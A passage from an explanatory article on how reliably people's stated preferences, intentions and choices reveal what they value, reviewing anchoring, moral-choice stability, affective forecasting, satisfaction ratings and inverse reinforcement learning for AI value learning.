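| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Students with high numbers would pay two to three times as much for the same things. Yet over 95% of the class valued the keyboard above the trackball, and a similar majority valued the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness". Psychologists call the irrelevant number an anchor.

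The students may not have known how much they would enjoy a trackball, so Ariely and colleagues also had people price something they had just experienced, an unpleasant noise. They played 132 people a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds, then asked some of them whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then set their own price for hearing more. People who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, and people who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60. Both groups sensibly wanted more money for longer noises, but the gap between the groups' prices had not narrowed after nine rounds.

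The first number people encounter seems to matter most. In another experiment, 44 people heard three different noises, each with its own anchor. Half got the anchors in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents, and the other half got them in reverse. By the third noise everyone had considered the same three amounts, but those who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who started at 90 asked for 63.

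Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with only a rough range of acceptable prices. A shopper might be willing to pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If she happens to agree to $25, she will then pay at least $25 for a better bottle. Her answers become consistent because she remembers the first one and keeps the others in line with it, so a value learner that checked them for consistency would find nothing wrong.

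In an experiment that used social security numbers as anchors for pricing the noise, participants also ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The anchors shifted their prices but had no detectable effect on this ranking. People may know quite well how bad a noise is compared with other nuisances, but have little idea how to turn that into dollars.

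The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The samples were small and came almost entirely from one university, although Ariely and colleagues cite earlier experiments by others in which anchors changed the prices people put on lotteries and public goods. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same three researchers point out that if people don't reliably know what they like, economists can't assume that voluntary trades make them better off.

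### How often do people repeat their own moral choices?

A person could have no settled price for a noise and still hold settled moral views. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a question AI researchers use when they build models of people's moral judgements. Researchers usually ask each person such questions once, but Boerstler and colleagues repeated some of them in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

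Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in how many years of life they would gain, how many elderly dependents they had, how long they had waited, how many hours they could work afterwards, and their weight. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repetition harder to spot. They recruited 82 people and analysed the responses of the 52 who answered at least 300 questions.

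Three of the six pairs were easy, and people gave their usual answer to them at least 99% of the time. In one of the three hard pairs, patient A would gain ten years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese. Overall, participants chose A 53% of the time. On average, a participant departed from their usual answer to this pair about 14% of the time, and the figures for the other two hard pairs were similar. Only five of the 52 people always gave the same answer to each of the six pairs. In the smaller study, which had 19 people and used different features, participants departed from their usual answer 10% of the time on the one pair that really divided them.

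A rate of 14% understates how often two surveys would disagree. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and each occasion is independent, the chance that two of their answers match is 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%. This inconsistency also limits how well any predictor could score against a single answer.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for what made people change their answers. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, since people took longer over their unusual answers (13.7 seconds on average for the pair above, against 9.1 for their usual answers). The number of differences between the patients didn't explain it either, because the patients in one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, just as those in the hard pairs did.

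The best predictor of switching was how close the decision was for that participant. The researchers used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, and calculated a score for each patient from those weights. The smaller the gap between two patients' scores, the more often the participant switched. Across the hard pairs, the correlation between gap and stability was 0.54. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the choices used to estimate the weights included the repeated pairs, and repeated switching on a pair would pull its two scores together.

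If people change their answers mainly on close calls, many may be indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims could pick A on Monday and B on Thursday without changing their values. Boerstler and colleagues reply that the patients are not indifferent, so a system needs to recognise a tie instead of treating one day's answer as a settled preference. Answers on close calls are also the ones a value learner can trust least, even though they are the most informative about where someone draws the line between one patient and another.

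The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predicted choices across millions of possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs in the larger study, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. The gap between these figures is a poor measure of how much more people resemble themselves than strangers, because each model in the comparison between different people was trained on all of a person's sessions and so had far more data than a single-session model. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, even models of the same participant's separate sessions agreed only 89% of the time. Imperfect modelling could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions.

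These participants had nothing at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently. But an earlier study that Boerstler and colleagues cite found comparable instability in dilemmas about whether to sacrifice some people to save others. Between 8% and 20% of participants changed their verdict when they faced the same dilemma again.

### Constructed or discovered?

Slovic's review argues that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, and that the form of the question affects the result. It opens with a story from Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says that they "ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches. Simon and colleagues (2008) repeat a similar comparison from this literature,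 that preferences are more like buildings an architect creates than objects an archaeologist uncovers.

People can construct preferences only within limits. Nearly everyone ranked the keyboard above the trackball, and hardly anyone wavered over the easy kidney pairs. The view that people construct their preferences is most plausible for close decisions and for answers in unfamiliar terms, such as a price for a noise.

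The alternative is that people discover their preferences. They have underlying preferences but report them badly when a task is new, and their reports improve with practice and feedback. Plott became a leading advocate of this view, and supporters also cite the economist John List's field studies of experienced traders. The markets in which reversals disappeared fit this view well, since people there had repetition, feedback and a reason to care.

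People can become more consistent without discovering what they want. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which groups of six to eight students bid to hear noises for money. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had first considered 10 cents kept asking for much less than groups that had first considered a dollar. Their average bids for the longest noise were 67 cents and $2.11, respectively. Ariely and colleagues note that bidders in an earlier auction for gambles, run by Cox and Grether, had adjusted their bids in response to the market price. If people copy each other, a market can make them agree on an arbitrary number.

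A defender of discovery could fairly reply that 25 minutes of bidding is little practice, and that students in the auction had no way to learn that a price was wrong for them, whereas someone caught in a money pump quickly finds out that something is wrong. On this evidence, construction better explains the prices people put on unfamiliar things, but discovery remains plausible for choices that people make often and whose results they feel, such as which coffee to buy.

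If preferences are constructed, a system that asks people what they want also influences the answer. Suppose a shopping assistant begins by asking a customer whether she would spend $200 on a coat. Her later answers may be consistent with that figure only because the assistant mentioned it. A careful system would ask the same question in several ways, rely on the answers that stay the same, and treat the rest as a range. When people choose one option but put a higher price on another, the system could not settle the conflict by always trusting the choice. Slovic and his colleagues traced most of these reversals to people overpricing the long shot relative to their choices, but he warns that calling this "overpricing" doesn't make the choice the "true" preference.

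If people discover their preferences by trying things, their first answers are provisional. The system should let them try things, show them the results, ask again, and give more weight to the later answers. This works for choices people make often, such as which coffee to buy, but people choose a career or decide on a dying parent's treatment only a few times in their lives. The kidney participants answered up to 600 questions each but never got to see how a choice turned out.

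A developer could test which account fits a particular kind of question by randomly assigning users different first questions and then letting everyone practise. If people are discovering a preference, the groups' answers should converge with practice, wherever they started.

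## How well do people's statements forecast what they do and how they feel?

Statements about the future are easier to test than stated preferences. Researchers can wait and compare a statement about the future with what happens, but they cannot look inside a person to check whether a stated preference is the right one. If a student says she will vote next month, or a man says he is unhappy in his job, what they do next is evidence of how reliable the statement was.

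### From intentions to actions

Psychologists have often asked people what they intend to do and then checked what they did. Sheeran's *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002) combined ten meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier research) covering 422 studies. The main result of that analysis, as reported in Sheeran and Webb's *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016), was an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour. The 2016 paper also reports that intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes, social norms, perceptions of risk or personality do. For exercise alone, Yang, Li and Liu's *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 109 samples and 47,548 participants.

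The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that intentions account for, so 0.53 corresponds to about 28% and 0.41 to about 17%. Even these figures may overstate how well intentions predict behaviour, because many studies also rely on people to report what they did. Someone who said in January that he would run every week may be inclined to remember in March that he did. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites a review in which intentions, combined with people's sense of how much control they had, explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour but only 20% in behaviour that researchers measured objectively. For physical activity, another review found 26% and 12%.

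Sheeran compared people's intentions with their actions and found that most mismatches came from people who intended to act but didn't. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* cites his estimate that about 47% of people who intend to act fail to do so. A value learner can therefore probably trust people more when they say they won't do something than when they say they will.

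A correlation between intentions and behaviour does not show that the intentions cause the behaviour. A keen runner, for example, intends to run and does, but perhaps out of habit. Webb and Sheeran therefore collected 47 experimental tests in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), each of which randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average), but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

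Conner and Norman describe the experimental effects as considerably smaller than the correlational ones. Converted to correlations, they range from 0.08 to 0.18, against 0.40 to 0.48 in studies that only measured intentions. This comparison makes the experiments look more damaging than they are, because the treatments strengthened intentions only moderately. Suppose that intentions do cause behaviour and that the two correlate at 0.53. Someone whose intention is one standard deviation stronger should then score 0.53 standard deviations higher on behaviour, and strengthening intentions by 0.66 should change behaviour by

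0.53 × 0.66 ≈ 0.35

The figure from the experiments was 0.36. The close match is partly luck, since the two figures come from different sets of studies, and some treatments may have changed behaviour in ways other than by changing intentions. But Webb and Sheeran's result gives little reason to think intentions matter less than Sheeran's correlation suggests.

People who fail to do what they intended have forecast their behavior wrongly, but they may still have been right about what they wanted. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of just five seconds, and 24% forgot when something divided their attention. In another study, people who strongly intended to keep a psychotherapy appointment were less likely to turn up if they were worried about it. A patient who forgets her pills may want to take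 them as much as one who remembers. When people instead change their minds at the time of acting, it is less clear whether the plan or the change of plan reflects what they want.

### Would you buy a daffodil for charity?

People also tend to say they would pay more money than they do when the payment is real, which economists call "hypothetical bias." Before a flower sale for the American Cancer Society, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a daffodil. Nearly twice as many said yes as bought one. The study didn't measure how much students would pay, so it doesn't show how far people overstate the amount.

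People commonly expect to behave more generously than their peers. In *Feeling "holier than thou"* (2000), Epley and Dunning investigated whether this is because people think too badly of others or too well of themselves. They had students forecast their own behaviour and other students'. Dunning gives the results of three of the studies in *The paradox of knowing* (2013). In the last of these, two players could each cooperate with or betray the other.

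| Act | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

People were too optimistic about themselves but much more accurate about others. Epley and Dunning attribute this partly to people ignoring base rates (how often people in general do something) when they think about themselves. A student forecasting whether her classmates will buy a daffodil thinks about how many people usually stop at a charity stall, but she forecasts her own behaviour from her good intentions.

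An overall bias like this is fairly easy to correct. If 90% of students say they will vote and about 60% usually do, a system given the usual turnout can discount their answers. Working out which students will stay at home is harder, and in one of the voting studies students were barely better at predicting this about themselves than their peers were. Students' forecasts of their own voting correlated 0.51 with whether they voted. The correlation was 0.48 for forecasts by peers who had never seen the students' own forecasts but had five pieces of information about each student's view of the election.

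Dunning presents this as a failure of self-knowledge. But in the voting study in the table, the peers used information that came from the students, such as how interested they were in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won. If the five facts were of the same kind, the peers were relying on self-reports too. The students could describe their present attitudes well enough for a stranger to make a decent forecast, but their own forecasts added little. A machine could combine such answers as the peers did.

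People also underestimate how much a situation will affect them. Dunning and Emily Balcetis described an experiment to students in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces, and asked whether they would help pick them up. Students put their own chance of helping at about 90%, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected 72% of other people to help when alone and 50% to help in a group. When Balcetis and Dunning ran the experiment, 50% helped when alone and 23% helped in a group. The students were nearly right about how much difference a group would make to others, but they greatly overestimated how many would help.

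A student who is too optimistic about himself may also turn down something that would help. In another study, participants thought that a service offering savings tips and monitoring their spending would do almost nothing to help them keep to a budget, because they believed success depended on how strongly they intended to save. Participants randomly assigned to the service were about 11% more likely to reach their goals. People who estimated its effect on others had guessed 17%.

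The size of these errors varies between cultures. At a summer school on Mallorca, researchers asked children how many sweets they would give to other children, then asked for the sweets a week later. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave many fewer than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had said. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, found a similar pattern across three studies of sharing a reward, donating money and avoiding rude behaviour. A correction that works for American students could therefore make forecasts worse for people whose predictions were already accurate.

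### What friends can see and what they can't

Questions about voting and giving to charity have an obviously flattering answer. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) compared self-knowledge with outside opinion on more ordinary behaviour. Participants carried a small audio recorder for four days, and researchers used the recordings to tell whether they were talking, laughing, arguing, attending a class or listening to music. The participants and their closest friends and relatives also rated how the participants typically behaved. The friends and relatives were as accurate as the participants. The two sets of ratings often predicted behaviour independently, so a forecaster would do better with both than with either alone.

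Earlier research had given conflicting answers, which Vazire and Mehl attribute to differences in how the studies measured behavior. In laboratory studies, other people's descriptions of a person matched the person's behavior at least as well as the person's own did. In one, observers' records of participants' behavior correlated 0.44 on average with acquaintances' descriptions of the participants and 0.28 with the participants' descriptions of themselves. In studies of everyday life, people seemed to know themselves better, but those studies had used people's own later reports as the record of their behavior. Someone who wrongly thinks he is a good listener will probably also report having listened well.

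Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people should judge their own traits better than others do when the traits are hard to observe, such as anxiety, and that others should judge better when people care a lot about how they score, as with intelligence. To test this, Vazire had 165 participants rate themselves and had up to four friends and four strangers rate each of them. As an objective check, participants also took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and gave a speech about their own body to stern-looking experimenters, a task that makes people anxious.

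The results broadly fitted the proposal. *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2010) reports that participants judged their own anxiety best, even strangers did as well as anyone on extraversion, and friends were better judges of intelligence and creativity. Writing for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explains that some people overrated themselves on these desirable traits and others underrated themselves, so their ratings had almost no relationship to reality. Friends were often more generous than the participants, but still gave higher ratings to the people who deserved them.

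Later research on abilities only partly agrees. *Believing in one's abilities* reports that other people often judged someone's verbal intelligence better than the person did. But both the person and others usually had some insight into the person's numerical intelligence and creativity, and people mostly knew more than others did about how well they understood themselves and got on with people.

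Traits such as intelligence are not preferences, so applying these findings to value learning requires some caution. Many preferences are like anxiety: other people can't easily see them, and there is little shame in admitting them. A man who says he finds parties exhausting is probably the best authority on that. But if he says he cares deeply about the poor, he has more reason to want it to be true, and his friends may be better judges of how much it affects what he does.

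Friends can also be wrong about private feelings because they judge by what they see. Dunning, who is mostly sceptical of self-knowledge, cites research on students who had reservations about heavy drinking but went along with it because they didn't realise that others felt the same. Someone watching them would have concluded that they liked getting drunk. Asking them anonymously how they felt would have been more informative. Relatives who guess what treatment a patient would want face a similar problem if the patient has always kept her fears to herself.

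### Numbers for feelings

Some of the best evidence for self-report comes from surveys that ask people to rate their satisfaction with a job or a marriage from 0 to 10. These ratings look especially hard to defend because satisfaction has no unit. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) tested whether the ratings predict what they call "get-me-out-of-here actions". They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for between 20 and 34 years. They compared each year's ratings with whether people moved house, separated from their partner, changed jobs or went into hospital the following year.

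They then compared a forecast based on a single satisfaction rating for the relevant part of life with one based on socioeconomic facts, including the person's income, employment, education, marital status, number of children and region. The table gives the share of the variation in behaviour that each forecast accounted for, with the rating first and the socioeconomic facts second.

| Action in the following year | Germany | United Kingdom | Australia |
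|---|---|---|---|
| Moving house | 0.091 / 0.089 | 0.177 / 0.173 | 0.195 / 0.220 |
| Separating from a partner | 0.154 / 0.151 | 0.192 / 0.180 | 0.193 / 0.191 |
| Changing jobs | 0.103 / 0.090 | 0.044 / 0.020 | 0.200 / 0.186 |
| Going into hospital | 0.135 / 0.132 | 0.162 / 0.165 | 0.127 / 0.129 |

The single rating did better in nine of the 12 comparisons, though often by a tiny margin, as Kaiser and Oswald acknowledge. The figures also overstate how well the rating or the circumstances predict on their own, because both forecasts included the person's age, the survey year and an adjustment for how often that person took the action over the whole period. These shared inputs may account for much of each figure. It is still impressive that one answer, given in a few seconds, can match a whole set of facts about someone's circumstances.

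People's chance of leaving also fell by a roughly similar amount with each extra point of satisfaction. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive of Their Behavior* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting. It also mentions an earlier study in which people who gave their lives lower ratings had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years.

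Two people who are equally satisfied might give ratings of 6 and 8. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches wellbeing, points out that ratings are fully comparable only if the points on the scale mean the same thing to different people and at different times. Kaiser and Oswald avoid the problem of differences between people by comparing each person with their own average. A drop in a woman's job satisfaction from 8 to 6 can predict that she will leave even if her 6 means something different from her colleague's, as long as she uses the scale in much the same way from year to year.

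These results do not prove that the ratings measure feelings. Someone who has already decided to leave a job may give it a low rating for that reason, so that the rating forecasts the action by revealing a plan. Someone else may also make the decision, as when a doctor sends a patient to hospital. But the ratings contain information that behaviour can hide. Only 1–2% of partnerships ended each year, and in all three countries even the people least satisfied with their home life were usually still with their partner the following year. An observer who saw only that they had stayed could easily think they were content.

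Forecasting a feeling is harder than reporting one. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson led much of the research on how well people predict their own emotions, which psychologists call affective forecasting. Studies usually find that people overestimate how strongly they will feel. The psychologist Rimma Teper attributes this to "focalism", concentrating on one event and leaving out everything else that will be going on. A man who imagines losing his job may picture months of misery and forget that he will also be seeing his friends and watching his daughter learn to swim. People can also misjudge the effect of their current state. Sheeran and Webb cite research showing that people who set goals when calm or well fed fail to allow for how anger or hunger will affect them later.

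Psychologists disagree about how much people exaggerate their future feelings, partly because forecasts and later reports don't always measure the same thing. Suppose a voter predicts how unhappy she will be about her candidate's defeat, and a researcher later asks how happy she is in general. Her answers could differ even if her forecast was perfect, because her general happiness also depends on her work, health and marriage. Exaggerated forecasts may also be good enough for some purposes. Someone who overestimates how bad it would be to lose a job or a parent can still know which would be worse. The exaggeration matters more when a decision depends on how intense a feeling will be, as when someone decides how much to spend on insurance against losing a job.

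### When to take people at their word

The most useful sign that someone will carry out an intention is that they keep giving the same answer when asked about it. Conner and Norman report that, across seven studies of physical activity, intentions correlated 0.60 with behaviour when they were stable over time and 0.27 when they were not. Sheeran and Webb add that stability is a better guide than how certain people say they are. A developer would therefore learn more by repeating a question a week later than by asking users how sure they are.

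This is also a reason to prefer forecasts about the near future. An intention can guide someone only if they still have it when the time comes, and a long delay gives them more chances to change their mind. Forecasts about the distant future can still be useful if the intention lasts. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, people's intentions to eat healthily predicted what they ate over six years better when those intentions had stayed the same for six months.

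Familiarity makes people's statements better forecasts of their behaviour, up to a point. Kraus, in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour, with stronger relationships when people had direct experience of the thing in question. Someone who has tried cycling to work, for example, knows about the hill and the rain. But once an action becomes a habit, intentions matter less. A man who has driven to work for ten years may sincerely intend to take the train on Monday but drive out of habit.

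Questions should also match the behaviour they are supposed to predict. Conner and Norman criticise studies that ask people whether they intend to meet an official exercise guideline, such as five sessions of at least 20 minutes a week, and then measure their total activity. A person could meet the guideline as intended and still score low on total activity. People are also more likely to act on their intentions when the action is easy, and some studies find a weaker link between intentions and behaviour among poorer people, who may have less time and money to carry out their plans.

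How well an intention predicts behaviour also depends on the reason behind it. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict behaviour better when they come from a person's own view of the action than from social pressure, and better when they draw on feelings about doing it than on thoughts about its consequences. Anticipating regret also seems to strengthen the link between intentions and behaviour. In a study of attendance at cervical screening, asking women whether they would regret not going had this effect, but only if that question came before the one about intentions.

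Forecasts are least trustworthy when one answer would make the person look good, as it would for most of the acts that Epley and Dunning studied. Telling other people about a plan can also make someone less likely to carry it out when the plan serves an identity, such as being a good student. In experiments that Sheeran and Webb cite, people did less once someone else had noticed their intention, apparently because they already felt they had the identity. For predictions that matter, Dunning recommends asking people what others would do in the same situation. In the daffodil study, that question gave a much better estimate of how many students would buy a flower, but it could not identify which ones.

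## Can preferences be read from behaviour instead?

A value learner could also ignore what people say and infer their preferences from their choices. The economist Paul Samuelson developed this idea, known as revealed preference, in the 1930s and 1940s. It avoids some of the problems with surveys. For example, a man can exaggerate his generosity to a researcher, but his bank statements will show what he gave.

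People sometimes do things they would rather not do. Suppose Ben says he is on a diet, then eats a slice of cake at a party. He may have wanted the cake more than he wanted to lose weight, or he may have wanted to lose weight more and given in. Revealed preference, taken literally, always gives the first explanation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) accepts revealed preference as a good enough approximation for many purposes, but points out that failing to reach a goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail.

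### Working backwards from choices

AI's counterpart to revealed preference is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that gets the most reward. In chess, for example, the reward might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. IRL is useful when nobody knows how to write down the reward function, as with a robot that has to scramble an egg.

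Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that econometricians have developed very similar mathematics for the same problem. Both fields commonly assume that people choose better actions more often, but not every time. The probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/σ)

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after choosing a, including later rewards, and σ is the amount of noise in their choices. For any two actions, this gives

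Q(a) − Q(b) = σ ln(P(a)/P(b))

If Ben eats cake nine times out of ten and σ is 1, then eating cake is worth about 2.2 units (ln 9) more to him than refusing it. The method treats the one refusal as noise.

Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Travel suits the method well because most people take a fairly sensible route to where they want to go.

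One reason to estimate a reward, rather than train a system to predict behaviour directly, is that rewards can help forecast what people will do when their circumstances change. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so its history contains little evidence about how people would respond to a lower one. Researchers estimated Danes' preferences from how they owned and traded cars, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

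Even if people choose rationally, several reward functions may explain the same behaviour. A woman who walks to the bus stop every morning may want to get to work, or she may like her routine. If the buses stopped running, she would go to the train station in the first case and to the bus stop as usual in the second. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward equal to the logarithm of how often a person takes each action always fits the behaviour perfectly, but using it amounts to assuming that people like doing whatever they do.

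Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by watching people in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds that some questions have the same answer under every reward that fits the observed behaviour, so researchers can answer them without knowing which reward is correct. But both approaches assume that researchers already know how people's preferences lead to their behaviour.

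### Three explanations for a slice of cake

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. Together they produce a policy π, a complete description of what the person would do in every situation:

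p(R) = π

An observer who wants to learn a person's reward function R has to infer it from their policy π, without knowing the planner p that turns R into π. At least three pairs of planner and reward predict that Ben will eat the cake.

| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | How Ben chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He rationally pursues cake | 1 | 0 | He takes the action with the highest reward |
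| He wants to avoid cake but is perfectly perverse | −1 | 0 | He takes the action with the lowest reward |
| He has no goals | 0 | 0 | He follows a fixed rule to eat cake at parties |

Another possibility is that Ben wants to lose weight but finds cake hard to resist when it is in front of him. Most people who know Ben would probably choose this explanation, but his behaviour fits the other three just as well.

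Watching Ben for longer would not help. If he refuses cake on Monday and joins a gym on Tuesday, the first explanation can assign a reward of 1 to each of those actions and 0 to anything else. The second can reverse the signs, and the third can add two more rules. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs "degenerate". They assume in their proof that the observer knows everything Ben would do in every situation, so the problem remains even with unlimited data.

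Armstrong and Mindermann also prove more generally that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and just output the behaviour. Ben's behaviour therefore does not rule out any reward function, including one that values only the number of pigeons in Venice. An AI system that tried to help him with no other assumptions could do very badly. They cite an earlier theorem showing that, whatever the system does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

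### Does the simplest explanation help?

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. It seems that this principle should rule out the theory that a man who eats cake wants to avoid it and does the opposite of everything he wants.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, written K. Suppose (p, R) is the simplest pair that fits Ben's behaviour. A program that produces p and R can apply one to the other and obtain π. With a few more lines, it can turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the first, it only has to assign a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, then add a planner that picks the highest reward. So for each degenerate pair,

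K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of the extra lines. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits. This assumes a reasonable programming language, in which the extra steps are short, since someone could always invent a language that represents their favourite pair with a single character.

The same argument applies to opposite rewards. If every reward in a pair that fits is reversed, and the planner reverses them back before choosing, the behaviour is identical and the program's length barely changes. Simplicity therefore does little to settle whether Ben wants to lose weight and sometimes fails, or wants to gain weight and fails in exactly the opposite cases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that also counting the program's running time would not solve the problem.

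They also believe that the reasonable pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's wants and mistakes, is not close to the simplest. If so, Occam's razor would favour the degenerate pairs over it. This is a conjecture, which they support with three informal arguments. First, human error is complicated. A full account of Ben would have to specify how much an irrelevant number affects the price he would pay for wine and, separately, for chocolate. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even for one person on different occasions, so a reasonable pair must contain information that is not in the behaviour. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate wants from mistakes.

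These arguments are weaker than the proof. The reasonable pair could be very complicated and still be the simplest way to generate Ben's behaviour, because his behaviour is also very complicated. If Ben's brain contains something like a wish to lose weight and a weakness for cake, the shortest program for his behaviour might have to include both. The long search for a method is not strong evidence either. Physicists have not found a complete set of laws, but few conclude from this that the true laws must be more complicated than some trivial alternative.

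The second argument is the best of the three. A reasonable pair specifies how far Ben falls short of what he wants in every situation, whereas the first and third explanations in the table imply that he never falls short. Describing his mistakes takes extra code unless his behaviour contains a simple clue to them. Nobody has found such a clue or shown that none exists.

Even if the conjecture is false, the reasonable pair might be only a few lines of code shorter than its rivals, and a different programming language could reverse the order. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions.

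### Modelling ignorance and temptation

One way to supply such assumptions is to write down specific mistakes that people make. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) modelled false beliefs and plans that people make but later abandon. They give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats smoking as his preference may predict his behaviour well and still be wrong about what he values.

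Their model of temptation reduces the value of a reward that is d days away by the factor

1 / (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1. Someone who can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow values the second at $55 and takes the $100. If both payments are a month later, $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 after 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and take the $100.

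Evans and colleagues imagined two people walking to lunch who would both rather eat at a vegetarian café than a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and goes in for a doughnut. She is "naive" because she does not foresee the temptation. Beth is "sophisticated" because she does foresee it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The researchers then worked backwards from the routes. They described a possible person by how much they value each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how impatient they are, how noisy their choices are, and whether they foresee their own temptations. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible person from their actions:

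P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

The model inferred from Alice's route that either her choices were very noisy or she was naive. If she was naive, she must have valued the café more than the doughnut shop, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

In another example, someone went to the doughnut shop twice and took Beth's long route to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, even though they had chosen doughnuts more often. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

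Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with the judgements of human participants. The 120 people who had seen earlier evidence that a walker preferred the café gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, without this evidence, wrote their own explanations. The model and these participants agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, but ignorance and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation. For example, one participant suggested that the walker didn't know there was a closer doughnut shop.

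In the example with two trips for doughnuts and one to the café, 54% of 50 participants thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as similar to the model's 0.59, but the model's figure is a degree of confidence, not a share of people. They report a margin of error of seven percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The walkers were imaginary, so nobody could check the model or the participants against a real person's preferences. Evans and colleagues call for better standards than human judgement.

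The model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by allowing only certain planners. When one of its settings, α, is zero, people choose at random, and the higher α is, the more reliably they choose what they value most. A negative α would describe the perverse Ben, who tends to choose what he values least. The model doesn't allow a negative α, so it excludes Ben regardless of the evidence. That is a normative assumption, although few people would object to it.

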